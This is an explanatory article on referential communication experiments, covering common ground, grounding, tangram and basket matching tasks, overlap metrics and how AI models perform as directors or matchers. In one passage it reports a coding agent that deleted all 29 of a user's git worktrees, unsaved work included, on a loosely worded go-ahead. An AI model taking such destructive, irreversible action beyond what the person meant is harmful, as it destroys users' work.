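# Testing whether an AI picks out what a person is referring to: methods and lessons from referential communication experiments

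## What it means for two partners to share a referent

Referential communication is the use of language to get someone to pick out a particular thing. Linguists call the thing a speaker means the referent, and the words the speaker uses for it a referring expression. Psychologists have studied the process since the 1960s, mostly with a task in which one partner, the director, describes a set of objects and the other, the matcher, has to find them. More recently, researchers have put AI models in one of the two roles, because people now give AI assistants instructions that work only if the assistant picks out what the person means.

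Suppose a person preparing a slide deck types "fix the old chart" to an AI assistant. Two charts in the deck fit the phrase, one that the person drew months ago and one that they drew yesterday from 2019 figures. The assistant can understand every word and make a competent repair, but to the wrong chart. Better English would not help it, because the sentence alone doesn't show which chart the person means.

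Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this problem with a puzzle. A human Helper sees a target pattern of four blocks, and an AI Worker (GPT-4.1, GPT-5 or GPT-5.5) sees 24 pieces, many of them alike. An instruction to place "the pink spiral piece" can look complete to the Helper while the Worker has two pink spirals to choose from. When the set included pieces that were easy to confuse with the intended one, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the uncertainty the models reported when asked barely changed.

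### What a phrase means and what a speaker means by it

*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) separates semantic reference from speaker's reference. Semantic reference concerns what a phrase such as "the clown with the red nose" means in English. Speaker's reference concerns what a person does when they use those words to refer to a particular clown.

What a speaker refers to can be very different from what the words literally mean. Clark and Marshall, in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981), borrow an example from the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg in which a waiter tells a colleague that the ham sandwich is sitting at table six, meaning the customer who ordered it. Clark and Brennan, in *Grounding in Communication* (1991), give the example of a man who says "my dogs" and means his feet. Knowing the dictionary meanings of "ham sandwich" and "dogs" isn't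 enough for a listener to identify the customer or the feet.

The same words can also pick out different things on different occasions. Clark and Bangerter's *Changing Ideas about Reference* (2004) describes an experiment from the early 1980s in which a student handed people on the Stanford campus a photograph of Ronald Reagan, then US president, beside David Stockman, the director of the federal budget office. When the student asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", 80% answered Reagan and nobody answered Stockman. When he asked "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", 20% answered Stockman and nobody answered Reagan. Everyone else wanted to know which man he meant. The photograph and the words "this man" were the same each time, but the first question implied that people would know the man and the second implied that they probably wouldn't. People combined that hint with Reagan's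 fame to work out whom the student had in mind.

### Common ground

People draw on common ground when they refer to things. Herbert Clark's entry on it in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, defines it as everything that the members of a group know, perceive or take for granted and also "believe they share" with one another. The hard part is "believe they share", because two people can both know something without believing that they share the knowledge. It is then not common ground, and a reference that depends on it can fail.

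Two partners can both know which thing a phrase fits and still misunderstand each other, as Clark and Marshall show with a film listing. Ann and Bob look at the early edition of the newspaper together and read that *A Day at the Races* is playing at the Roxy that night. The late edition corrects the film to *Monkey Business*. Bob sees the correction and circles it in red. Later Ann sees the correction and Bob's circle, but Bob has no way of knowing that she has. Now both know which film is on, and Ann knows that Bob knows. She asks him whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight. Bob does not know that Ann saw the correction and thinks she is still going by the early edition, so he will probably take her to mean *A Day at the Races*.

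Supplying that missing piece does not solve the problem. Clark and Marshall describe further versions, with a blue pencil mark and a glance in a mirror, and each fills the gap in the last one but opens another a level higher. A speaker who had to check every level would never finish, yet people choose such phrases in a few seconds. Checking only the first few levels is not much more plausible, because by the OECS entry's count, four levels involve 30 separate propositions for two people and more than 11,000 for a group of ten.

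Clark and Marshall's answer, which builds on the philosopher David Lewis, is that people look for a good basis and leave the levels alone. If Ann and Bob sit with a candle between them, each looking at the candle and at the other, that one scene justifies every level at once. This allows a short definition that refers to itself. A proposition *p* is common ground for A and B if:

(i) A and B have the information that *p* and that (i).

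Partners usually treat a thing as shared because they perceive it together, because one has mentioned it to the other, or because both belong to a community in which everyone knows it. The weaker this evidence is, the more a speaker has to assume. If the candle is in plain view, Ann need only assume that Bob is attentive and rational. If she is referring to a candle she mentioned earlier, she must also assume that he understood her and can recall it.

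The same test applies to the old chart. If the person sees the finished slide and the assistant receives only the underlying file, they do not perceive the chart together. If they discussed the chart last week, that conversation is a basis for common ground only if the assistant still has some record of it and the person has reason to think so. In the entry, Clark is pessimistic, arguing that chatbots lack human biographies, which limits the personal common ground they can build, and that the only community they share with English-speaking users is that of English speakers. Clark offers no experimental evidence for this. A model with a log of earlier exchanges does have a record of joint experience, but how it uses that record needs to be tested.

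### Two models of referring

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs contrast two accounts of how speakers refer to things. In one, which they call the literary model, people refer as if they were writing to distant readers. The speaker utters a standard noun phrase (a name, a definite description or a pronoun), intending it to identify the referent uniquely against common ground. The act of referring is complete once the speaker has said the phrase, and the listener has no influence on the process. Clark and Bangerter compare this view of language to dropping a postcard in a mailbox, an act that is the same whether or not anyone reads the card.

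In the collaborative model, a reference is complete only when the speaker has *presented* a phrase and the listener has *accepted* it. If the phrase is inadequate, either partner can repair it, expand it or replace it with a different description, and the new version also needs acceptance. In one recording, from a task in which pairs of students arranged abstract figures, a director described a figure as a person carrying something like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether he meant the guy pointing to the left. He said yes, and in the next round he used her description himself. Pairs settled only 18% of first-round placements with one simple phrase and one acceptance, so this extra work was normal at first.

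Clark and Bangerter discuss a recorded everyday conversation in which a woman wants to mention a couple named Ford. She says "Fords?" with a rising tone and pauses. Her friend does not respond, so she tries "Mrs Holmes Ford?" and then "the cellist?", and her friend breaks in with "Oh yes". On the literary model, she made two failed references and then a successful one, whereas on the collaborative model the two women made a single reference together. Clark and Bangerter find two goals in the exchange. One is identification, which means getting the listener to pick out the right person. The other is grounding, in which both partners establish that she has done so.

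Clark and Brennan define grounding as the process by which partners try to reach the mutual belief that they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. People look for positive evidence of understanding, such as an "uh huh", a fitting next turn or continued attention, rather than assuming it until somebody complains. This evidence is not proof because, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out, a listener who lets the conversation go on signals that she has understood, but she may be mistaken or bluffing.

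The best evidence of understanding also depends on what is being communicated. Clark and Brennan observe that callers to directory enquiries repeat a telephone number verbatim, which works because only the digits have to be right. To check a referent, people often offer a different description. For example, when one speaker mentions "that young gentleman" from the park, the other asks whether he means Joe Wright. The AI Workers in the puzzle often repeated the Helper's ambiguous description, which showed that they had received the words but not which piece they had taken.

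The models also seldom asked for clarification. Poelitz and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of instruction turns and GPT-5 on 16.7%, the lowest and highest rates among the three models. In another of the Stanford experiments, people saw a photograph of four flowers, none of which stood out, and heard a question about the colour of "this flower"; 85% of them asked for clarification. The comparison is loose because the models' rates cover clear puzzle instructions as well as vague ones. But even when the models reported the most uncertainty, they went ahead without asking on most turns.

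### Least collaborative effort and "good enough"

The woman who said "Fords?" suspected that the name might not be enough, but used it anyway. Older theories of least effort do not easily explain this, because they predict that a speaker will use the shortest phrase that singles out the referent. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs replace them with the *principle of least collaborative effort*, under which partners try to minimize their combined work, from the first presentation to the final acceptance. A rough phrase and a quick correction can take the pair less work than a perfect phrase that the speaker needs a long time to plan. Sometimes the speaker cannot plan a perfect phrase at all, because they do not know what the listener will recognize.

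The method that takes the least effort depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan apply the principle to a study by Philip Cohen in which tutors explained how to assemble a pump. On the telephone, tutors tended to have the student confirm which part they meant before saying what to do with it. At a keyboard, where taking turns requires more effort, they put the part and the action into one message. "Fix the old chart" likewise combines the object and the action. If the principle is right, a separate check on the referent is one of the first things people drop when they type.

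Partners also stop well short of certainty, seeking understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's words. Someone who asks where you live in order to visit will listen more carefully than someone making conversation at a party. Listeners are under pressure to accept a reference, since asking a question takes an extra turn and may make one partner look incompetent. So they let some uncertainty pass, trusting that later talk will resolve it or that it will not matter.

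Whether two partners share a referent can matter a good deal when the next step is an action. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes having built up about 30 worktrees, which are separate working copies of a software project. Claude Code, a coding agent, offered to remove "the ones you don't need anymore", and he told it to go ahead. He meant the stale ones, but the agent deleted all 29 that remained, including the unsaved work in them. The agent had presented the phrase and he had accepted it, but they hadn't settled which worktrees it covered. His hasty yes would have been good enough if he could have undone the deletion. This is one engineer's account of one accident, so it doesn't show how common such accidents are.

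### Other uses of the word "grounding"

AI researchers also use "grounding" for several other things, and readers can easily mistake a result about one of them for a result about conversation. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (Chandu, Bisk and Black, 2021) reports that researchers in language technology use the word for any linking of text to data or to something other than text. In this sense, matching the words "pink spiral" to a region of an image counts as grounding, though "visual matching" is a less confusing name for it.

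Symbol grounding, the link between words and what they stand for, is a separate matter. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols inside a machine could mean anything in themselves. He compared the machine to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every string of characters leads only to more strings. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, report that grounding can emerge in language models without training aimed at it, and locate the effect in the middle layers of the network. Their finding bears on whether a model connects the word "spiral" to spirals, but it doesn't show a Helper which of two spirals the model has picked out.

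Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five senses of "grounding": referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. Clark and Brennan use the communicative sense, which *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies to people working with AI. Even the longer labels can mislead, because Coelho Mollo and Millière use "referential grounding" for the connection between a system's internal states and the world, while Poelitz and colleagues use it for the way partners establish a referent by talking.

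### The right object, the same words, a shared history

Two partners may understand each other, they may have agreed on a name, and their past together may have produced that agreement. Each of these can hold without the others, so a matcher picking up the right piece and saying "okay, the ice skater" does not by itself show that all three are true.

Partners can find the right object without sharing words for it. One pair in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's study never came to see one of the figures the same way, and the director ended up calling it "your monk and my machine-gun". The phrase identified the figure because each partner knew what the other called it.

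Partners can also use the same words but mean different objects. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded exchanges from the puzzle, and some of them saw only the Worker's original message, with its board hidden. These participants accepted 78% of the wrong placements and did no better than chance at telling right placements from wrong ones. When the message described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt on turns that the researchers knew to be wrong, acceptance of wrong placements fell to 36%. A live partner might catch more errors, since these participants could not question the Worker. Still, an experimenter has to check which piece the AI chose, because neither a repeated phrase nor a person's "fine" shows that it is the right one.

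Shared history is the hardest of the three to demonstrate. A matcher may respond correctly to "the ice skater" because the pair settled on that name earlier, which psychologists call a conceptual pact, or because the figure looks like an ice skater to anyone. In *Unconfounding Common Ground*, Keysar (1997) argued that experiments often fail to rule out the second, simpler explanation, and proposed keeping the information the same while varying only whether the partners share it. This rule suits AI models well because a model that has read the transcript of an earlier conversation can reuse a name from it with anybody. To test whether the model treats the name as agreed with one person, an experimenter would give it the same transcript each time and change only whether its current partner was the person in that conversation.

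## Setting up the matching task and measuring what a pair does

To test whether two partners share a referent, an experimenter has to know which object the director meant and which one the matcher chose. Ordinary conversation seldom leaves a record of either, so in the matching task the experimenter assigns the targets and the matcher has to move a card or click on a picture. Robert Krauss and his colleagues devised the task in the 1960s, and later experimenters adapted Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's version for large online samples and for AI partners.

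### The 1986 experiment

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs seated two students at tables with an opaque screen between them. Both had the same 12 cards, each showing a tangram, a black figure built from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order, in two rows of six. The other, the matcher, had them in a random order. The director went through the positions from 1 to 12 while the matcher rearranged her cards to match his. They could talk as much as they liked. The experimenters then told them which positions were wrong, put both sets in a new random order and started the next round.

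Eight pairs played six rounds each, which took about 25 minutes and produced 576 placements. Only 2% of the placements were wrong, so accuracy had almost no room to improve, but the pairs did less work in later rounds. Between rounds 1 and 6, the average number of words directors used per figure fell from 41 to 8, and their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The share of placements that needed only a simple phrase and an "okay" rose from 18% in round 1 to 55% in round 2 and 84% in round 6.

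One director's descriptions of the same figure got shorter over the rounds. In round 1 he described "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". In round 2 this became "the person ice skating that has two arms?", and in round 3 "the person ice skating, with two arms". From round 4 on, he called it "the ice skater".

The series is tidier than most because this director needed only one turn in every round. Matchers usually contributed more. In round 1, they asked for more description on 36% of placements, and on 37% they offered a detail of their own for the director to confirm. By round 6, these shares had fallen to 3% and 2%. A pair in a later experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) was more typical. They used 54 words and six turns for a figure in the first round, 11 words and two turns in the third, and four words and two turns in the sixth.

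### Fewer cards left, or a shared history?

Directors also used fewer words as they moved through a single round, because each card the matcher places leaves fewer candidates for the next description. At position 1 the director must distinguish the figure from 11 others, at position 7 from five, and at position 12 from none. Some directors said only that number 12 was the last one.

The shrinking number of remaining cards can't fully explain the decline from position 1 to position 12, because the cards run out in the same way every round but the decline gets less steep. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs found that directors used 4.6 fewer words with each position in round 1, 1.0 fewer in round 2 and 0.4 fewer in round 6. Their explanation is that by the last round the partners had an agreed name for each figure. A name like "the ice skater" picks out one figure among 12 as easily as among three, so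 the number of cards left hardly matters.

An eight-word description has less room to shrink than a 41-word one, but the decline in round 6 is also smaller in proportion. A straight line through the round 1 average, falling 4.6 words per position, runs from about 66 words at the first position to about 16 at the last, a fall of three quarters. The same calculation for round 6 gives a fall from about 10 words to 6, or a little over two fifths. Some of the steep decline in round 1 may also come from pairs getting used to the task.

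The pattern is good evidence that earlier rounds matter, but it doesn't show that the history has to be shared. A director who had spent five rounds describing the figures to himself might also have settled on short names. To separate shared history from private practice, an experimenter has to change what the listener can do.

### What a responsive listener adds

Krauss and Weinheimer reported in 1964 that descriptions shorten with repetition. In one of their examples, speakers first described a figure as an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand and eventually called it "martini". In 1966 they varied the feedback that speakers received. According to Catchpole's (2006) summary in *Interaction in dialogue*, speakers shortened their descriptions with or without feedback, but shortened them most when the partner could reply and the speaker also received confirmation that the partner had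 succeeded. Practice alone therefore explains some of the shortening, and the listener's responses add to it.

Catchpole ran a similar comparison with 12 tangrams, each described eight times. Speakers first used about 29 words per figure, whether or not their partner could reply. By the eighth description, they used 6.5 words with a partner who replied and 15.9 with one who could not.

Much of this apparently large effect of the listener on how fast descriptions shrink depends on which words are counted. When a matcher asks a question, the director's answer adds to his word count for that figure. As matchers ask fewer questions, the total falls even if his opening description stays the same. When Catchpole counted only the speaker's first turn, the difference in the rate of shortening mostly disappeared, though first turns were still shorter throughout when the partner could reply. Speakers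 may have said less at first because they could add more later. However, counting only first turns is also biased, because the count stops as soon as the matcher speaks, so an interruption makes the description look short.

Catchpole also notes that in some experiments the speakers did not know that the experimenter had cut off their listeners' replies. It is unclear whether this was so in the 1966 study. A speaker who believes that the partner can answer may take silence as a sign of understanding or confusion, and will shorten or lengthen the description accordingly. A person who directs an AI should therefore know from the start whether it can reply.

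### The task in text

Most people type to AI models, so it matters whether the same pattern appears without speech. In *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019), Hawkins, Frank and Goodman moved the task to a chat window and recruited 480 people online. They used the tangrams from 1986 and again ran six rounds.

They built two versions. In the first, the matcher dragged 12 figures into order, as in the original. This made the text hard to analyse, because directors had to mention locations as well as figures, sometimes described several figures in one message, and could return to an earlier figure. In the second version, the computer privately highlighted one target at a time for the director, and the matcher clicked on a figure. Both partners could still write as much as they wanted. The researchers could link almost every description in this version to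 its target, and they based their analysis on 83 pairs who played it.

Descriptions became shorter over the rounds, as in the spoken task, although people used fewer words overall than they did when speaking. The share of matchers who sent at least one message fell from 75% in the first round to 4% in the last. Almost half of their messages contained a question mark.

Hawkins and colleagues also used the large sample to see how descriptions shrink. Words that disappeared together tended to belong to the same phrase. Between the first and last rounds, the number of determiners such as "the" fell by 91% and the number of nouns by 59%. Words that a director initially used for only one figure were more likely to survive than words used for several. Of the words in the final descriptions, 57% had been in the director's first description of the same figure. The rest included synonyms and names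 that came up later, such as "portrait", which one pair began to use only in round 3.

### Choosing the objects

Tangrams suit the task because people can see them in many ways. Different directors saw the ice skater as a ballerina or as a person with a leg sticking out at the back. None of these names is standard, so the partners have to settle on one. In a pilot with pictures of six common animals, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs found that many directors said things like "Number 4 is the zebra" the first time. A matcher can respond correctly to "the zebra" just by knowing the English word, without relying on anything the pair said earlier.

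Figures also differ in difficulty. The hardest tangram took an average of 26.5 words over the six rounds, and the easiest took 9.7. Experimenters therefore use every object once per round and compare descriptions of the same object, so that they don't mistake the effect of an easy set in the last round for learning.

With AI partners, the objects may also have appeared in the model's training data. Hawkins and colleagues released more than 15,000 utterances about the 1986 tangrams, and some of these may be in a newer model's training data. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, used pictures of baskets instead. An LVLM, or large vision-language model, takes images as well as text. People have no everyday names for the individual baskets, so the partners must work out descriptions as they do with tangrams. Zeng and colleagues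 contrast their baskets with the sets of four photographs used in an earlier experiment on adapting to a partner. Those photographs were far easier to tell apart and came from a public collection that the models may have been trained on.

### Extra objects and guessing

If both partners have the same 12 objects, the matcher can place the last one without understanding its description. If she has placed the first ten correctly, she also has a one in two chance of guessing the last two correctly. Zeng and colleagues gave the matcher extra baskets that were not in the director's set, four according to their task description and six according to a figure caption. With four extras, a matcher who has placed 11 baskets correctly still has five to choose from, so a guess has a one in five chance of being right.

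Extra objects also make it possible for a matcher to make just one error, by confusing one target with an extra card and getting the other 11 right. With exactly 12 cards for 12 places, any error means at least two, because a card in the wrong place takes another card's place.

A matcher can use elimination even when all the objects stay on the screen. In the highlighted version of Hawkins and colleagues' task, each tangram was the target once per round, and the matcher saw the correct answer after every choice. A matcher who kept track of the answers would know the twelfth target before the director described it. Few people are likely to do this, but a model that receives the full record of the game has all the earlier answers in its input. An experimenter can prevent this by adding objects that never become targets or by letting targets repeat unpredictably.

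### Free talk or one message per target

The simplest design allows the director one message and the matcher one choice. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) defines such a game for a set of images *C*. Each turn of the game consists of three things:

(*c*, *u*, *l*)

Here *c* is the target, *u* is the speaker's message and *l* is the image the listener picks. The pair succeeds if *l* = *c*. Both partners see the images and the complete record of earlier turns, but only the speaker sees the new target. This explicit definition is useful with AI models because it specifies what information each partner has.

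Allowing only one message per target makes the results easy to collect and score. But the matcher cannot ask which figure the director means, offer another description or say that she is confused, so her uncertainty shows up only if she chooses the wrong figure. A model can therefore do well without being able to repair a misunderstanding, and a model that would have asked a good question gets no credit for it.

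Free talk lets those abilities show. The data can still be orderly if the computer highlights one target at a time and leaves the chat open, as Hawkins and colleagues did. The talk still needs careful interpretation. In the first round of that experiment, matchers chose wrongly on 20% of turns when they sent a message and on 23% when they stayed silent, which is not a reliable difference. Asking may still have helped, because matchers may have asked mainly about the hardest figures.

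### Feedback after a choice

In the 1986 experiment, the students learned which positions were wrong only after they had finished a round. Hawkins and colleagues gave feedback after every choice, so that the director saw what the matcher had clicked and the matcher saw the true target. Directors shortened their description of a figure more if the matcher had got it right the last time than if she had got it wrong. The researchers checked whether an error made directors more careful in general, but the next description, of a different figure, did not become longer, so the directors were adjusting their descriptions of particular figures.

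Immediate feedback lets the matcher learn without discussing with the director how to see a figure. If she fails to recognize "the ice skater" and the screen then shows her the right figure, she can simply memorize the pairing. If accuracy improves, the partners may have reached an understanding through talk, or the matcher may have remembered the answers. Withholding feedback prevents this memorization, but it also means the partners can carry an undetected mistake from round to round. A test without feedback is closer to everyday use, since users often get no signal that an assistant has misunderstood them.

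### Fixed or alternating roles

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs drew lots for the roles, and each student kept the same role for all six rounds. Zeng and colleagues also kept roles fixed and tested all four combinations of person and AI. Fixed roles let an experimenter tell whether a model has trouble producing descriptions or understanding them. The roles also make different demands because the director takes most of the initiative.

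If the same partner directs every round, most of the repetition from one round to the next is the director repeating himself, which he might do without paying any attention to the matcher. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, which Zeng and colleagues describe, partners swapped roles every round. When a partner takes up a name after hearing the other use it, that is more direct evidence that the name has passed between them. However, swapping roles also means that a pair's score mixes both people's skill at describing with their skill at understanding.

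### Measuring accuracy and effort

*Accuracy* is the share of targets that the matcher gets right, and it needs to be compared with chance. A random click among 12 figures is right one time in 12, or about 8%. Someone who lays out all 12 cards at random also gets one right on average. These chance rates are only a lower bound on what guessing can achieve, because a matcher who understands some descriptions can eliminate those figures and guess better on the rest.

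Excluding pairs can also affect the comparison. Hawkins and colleagues excluded eight pairs who matched no more than eight of the 12 figures correctly in at least four of the six rounds, because they seemed to be guessing or rushing. This is a reasonable way to remove people who aren't trying, but if a study drops careless human pairs and keeps every AI pair, part of any human advantage comes from the exclusion rule.

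*Words* and *turns* measure effort, and papers count them differently. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs counted only the director's turns, so the minimum for a figure was about one. Catchpole counted both partners' turns, so an equally efficient exchange (a description and an "okay") came to two. Zeng and colleagues define a turn as everything one partner contributes before the other responds, even over several messages. They also timed each round, but time is a weaker measure because it includes reading and interface delays.

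The *length of the referring expression* covers only the words that describe the object, leaving out greetings, confirmations and instructions such as "put it in position 4". Zeng and colleagues count its content words, mainly nouns, verbs and adjectives. They had GPT-5 extract the expressions from the transcripts, and checked the method against 800 expressions extracted by hand from an older experiment. The two sets matched closely, scoring 0.86 out of 1 on a standard measure of shared wording.

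Zeng and colleagues calculate each measure for every pair in every round before averaging over pairs. Even 72 descriptions by one talkative director are evidence about only one pair.

### Lexical overlap

*Lexical overlap* measures how far a pair keeps to the same words. Zeng and colleagues compare each description with the previous description of the same object:

overlap = content words in the new description that were also in the previous one ÷ all content words in the new description

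If a word occurs twice in both descriptions, it counts twice. A related measure, *Jaccard similarity*, ignores repetitions and divides by the words of both descriptions together:

Jaccard similarity = distinct words in both descriptions ÷ distinct words in either description

The measured overlap between two descriptions depends on whether the number of shared words is divided by the length of the new description or the old one. Catchpole gives the example of a speaker who first described a guy who looked like he was going down on one knee, towards the right-hand side, and then said "Guy down on one knee". All five words of the second description were in the first, which had 16. Divided by the new words, overlap is 1. Divided by the old words, it would be 0.31, and the speaker would seem inconsistent only because his second description was shorter. Catchpole therefore divided by the new words,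 as Zeng and colleagues do. Jaccard similarity still partly penalizes shorter descriptions.

The ice skater series shows how the two measures behave. The table leaves out function words and general words such as "looks" and "has".

| Round | Content words | Length | Overlap | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | person, ice, skating, sticking, two, arms, front | 7 | – | – |
| 2 | person, ice, skating, two, arms | 5 | 1 | 5/7 |
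| 3 | person, ice, skating, two, arms | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | ice, skater | 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 5 | ice, skater | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | ice, skater | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both scores are lowest in round 4, when the lasting name first appears. Only "ice" carries over from round 3, so overlap is one word out of two. The two descriptions contain six distinct words in total, so Jaccard similarity is 1/6. Yet the director still sees the figure as somebody ice skating. Counting "skating" and "skater" as the same word would raise overlap to 1 and Jaccard similarity to 2/5, so a small decision about word forms can double a score.

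Another director's series from 1986 has an even lower overlap score. He called a figure an angel flying away in the first two rounds, "the, uh, flying one" in the third, and one that "looks like an angel" in the fourth. The third and fourth descriptions share no content words, so their overlap is 0, even though "flying" and "angel" both come from the same earlier description. A measure that compares only neighbouring rounds doesn't detect this connection.

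High scores can mislead too. A director who repeated the seven content words from round 1 in every later round would score 1 each time on both measures, the same as the director who settled on "the ice skater". Zeng and colleagues found something close to this in pairs of GPT-5.2 models, whose overlap stayed at 60% or more while their very long descriptions did not get shorter. Two strangers will also use some of the same words for the same figure by chance, so overlap needs to be compared with that of pairs who never spoke to each other.

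Length affects overlap even when nobody repeats a long description. In Catchpole's experiment, overlap rose from 0.49 to 0.83 when the partner could reply and from 0.58 to 0.79 when the partner could not. Speakers whose partner could reply also gave shorter descriptions, and shorter descriptions had higher overlap. The difference mostly disappeared once Catchpole compared the same rounds and took length into account, so it may not be the replies themselves that make speakers more consistent. It remains unclear whether saying less leads people to repeat themselves more, or whether people shorten their descriptions because the repeated words are enough.

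For these reasons, overlap must be read together with length, as Zeng and colleagues advise. If descriptions get shorter, keep most of their words and still lead the matcher to the right object, the pair has probably settled on a name. If overlap is high but length stays the same, the director may only be repeating the earlier description. If overlap drops suddenly and the description gets much shorter, the director could be seeing the object in a new way or could have condensed the same idea, as in going from "person ice skating" to "ice skater". Somebody has to read the transcript to find out which.

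## Putting an AI in the place of one partner

An experimenter who tests only pairs of a person and an AI can't tell why a pair does badly at the matching task. The objects may be hard for anyone to describe. The model may describe them badly, or it may describe them well but misread its partner's descriptions. The person and the model may also each be competent but work badly together.

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* describes a study in which 40 people each worked through four puzzles with GPT-4.1. The pairs did not become more accurate from one puzzle to the next, and partners shared few phrases for the pieces. But the study had no human pairs solve the same puzzles, so it can't show whether they would have improved.

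### What each pairing is for

Human-human pairs show how well people can do the task with a particular set of objects and chat window. AI-human pairs test whether people understand the model's descriptions, and human-AI pairs test whether the model understands people's descriptions. AI-AI pairs show whether the model can do the task at all when its partner has the same abilities and habits.

The four results also have to be read together. Suppose a model is a somewhat weaker director than a person and a somewhat weaker matcher, and nothing else matters. Two copies of it then have both weaknesses, and their score should be:

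AI-AI = AI-human + human-AI − human-human

If human pairs get 90% right, AI-human pairs 80% and human-AI pairs 70%, two copies of the AI should get 60%, because the losses of 10 and 20 points add up. If the two copies get 85% instead, the AI's lack of skill doesn't fully explain the mixed pairs' lower scores, since the same model does better in both roles when paired with itself. The sum is only a rough guide when scores are close to 0% or 100%, where they have little room to move.

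### Two copies of one model

Two copies of a model agree on a good deal before they exchange any messages, which is a reason not to use AI-AI pairs in place of mixed pairs. AI-AI pairs are cheap, though, because nobody has to recruit or pay participants.

Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, measured this kind of agreement with 100 puzzles that each have between three and eight correct answers. They recorded which correct answers people, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave, and scored the variety from 0 (always the same answer) to 1 (all correct answers equally often). People scored 0.82, Claude 0.48, Gemini 0.45 and GPT 0.29. On the Sudoku puzzles GPT scored 0.02, so two copies of it would nearly always have given the same answer without communicating. The three models also resembled one another more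 than they resembled people, and prompting them to take on a human persona did not reliably bring them closer to people.

The same thing could happen in the matching task, though it involves descriptions rather than puzzle answers. If the director and matcher have the same first idea about a figure, they need little talk to agree on it. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, name this as a limit of their AI-AI experiment, because two copies of one model may accept a proposed name more readily than two people or two different models would.

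Two AIs can also finish a game without using a skill that human partners rely on. In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and they can give only limited hints. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculated how likely each played card was to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. In human pairs, cards failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted, which suggests that players read more into a hint than it literally conveys. In AI-AI pairs the difference was close to zero, and most of the cards the AIs played were already certain to succeed. These AIs followed hand-written rules, so the figures don't apply to language models.

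### Baskets and free conversation

Zeng and colleagues ran all four pairings in their January 2026 study, with 89 pairs: 32 human-human, 22 human-AI, 17 AI-human and 18 AI-AI. Each pair arranged the same 12 baskets over four rounds, in a new order each round, and could chat as much as they liked. The AI was GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off so it would reply at conversational speed. The researchers instructed it to be concise but informative and to ask when it was unsure, and it received all the earlier messages. Participants knew that their partner would be a person or an AI, but not which.

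The matcher's screen also showed extra baskets, almost certainly six rather than the four in the task description. The model's instructions number the candidates from 1 to 18, and the group's June paper describes 12 targets out of 18. A matcher guessing the last basket therefore had a one in seven chance of being right.

The human pairs were a careful group, because the researchers removed sessions in which people cheated or ignored the instructions. Of the 53 pairs offered places, 32 provided usable data.

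These pairs behaved much like the students in the 1986 study. They placed 80% of the baskets correctly in the first round and over 90% in the fourth, and they needed fewer words and turns as they went on. One pair finished all four rounds in 28 minutes with two errors, both in round 1. By round 3 they were calling one basket the "scary rodent", a name the matcher had helped to form.

AI-AI pairs started with higher accuracy than human pairs, at 92%, then fell to 90%, 84% and 77%. They used about 1,350 words in round 1, roughly three times as many as human pairs, and still used about 1,380 in round 4. AI-human pairs also started above human pairs, at 85%, but lost about 15 points a round. Human-AI pairs had the lowest accuracy in round 1, and it barely changed, although they used more words and turns than any other pairing.

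The table gives the average change from one round to the next. Values in brackets are too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

| Pair (director first) | Accuracy, in points | Words | Turns | Content words in descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-human | +4.0 | −74.9 | −4.1 | −36.6 |
| AI-AI | −5.3 | (+10.6) | (−0.3) | (−1.8) |
| AI-human | −15.3 | (−24.7) | (+0.2) | −37.3 |
| Human-AI | (−1.1) | (−129.1) | −5.7 | −32.0 |

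GPT-5.2 as a director did much more harm with a human matcher than with a copy of itself. AI-AI pairs lost only 5.3 points a round, but would have lost about 20 (−15.3 − 1.1 − 4.0) if the model's weaknesses in the two roles had added up.

The descriptions in AI-human pairs got shorter, but not in the same way as those in human pairs. The model kept using new words, so the descriptions' overlap with the previous round fell by about 10 percentage points a round. A person who had learned to recognize a basket from one description then had to work out another.

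### How the conversations failed

When describing objects to a copy of itself, GPT-5.2 wrote long descriptions and did not shorten them in later rounds. In one AI-AI pair, the director described a picnic basket as exhaustively in round 4 as in round 1, mentioning its hinged lid, the side it opened on and its central strap. The matcher repeated most of this and asked for confirmation, although it had placed the basket correctly every time.

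In one human-AI pair, the target was a basket shaped like a rabbit. The model asked in both of the first two rounds whether the rabbit had little feet, and the human director then began using the word "feet" too. By round 4, the director had dropped the rabbit's red eyes and typed "the front facing rabbit with feet". The model restored that detail when it confirmed the target as the rabbit "with red eyes and little feet".

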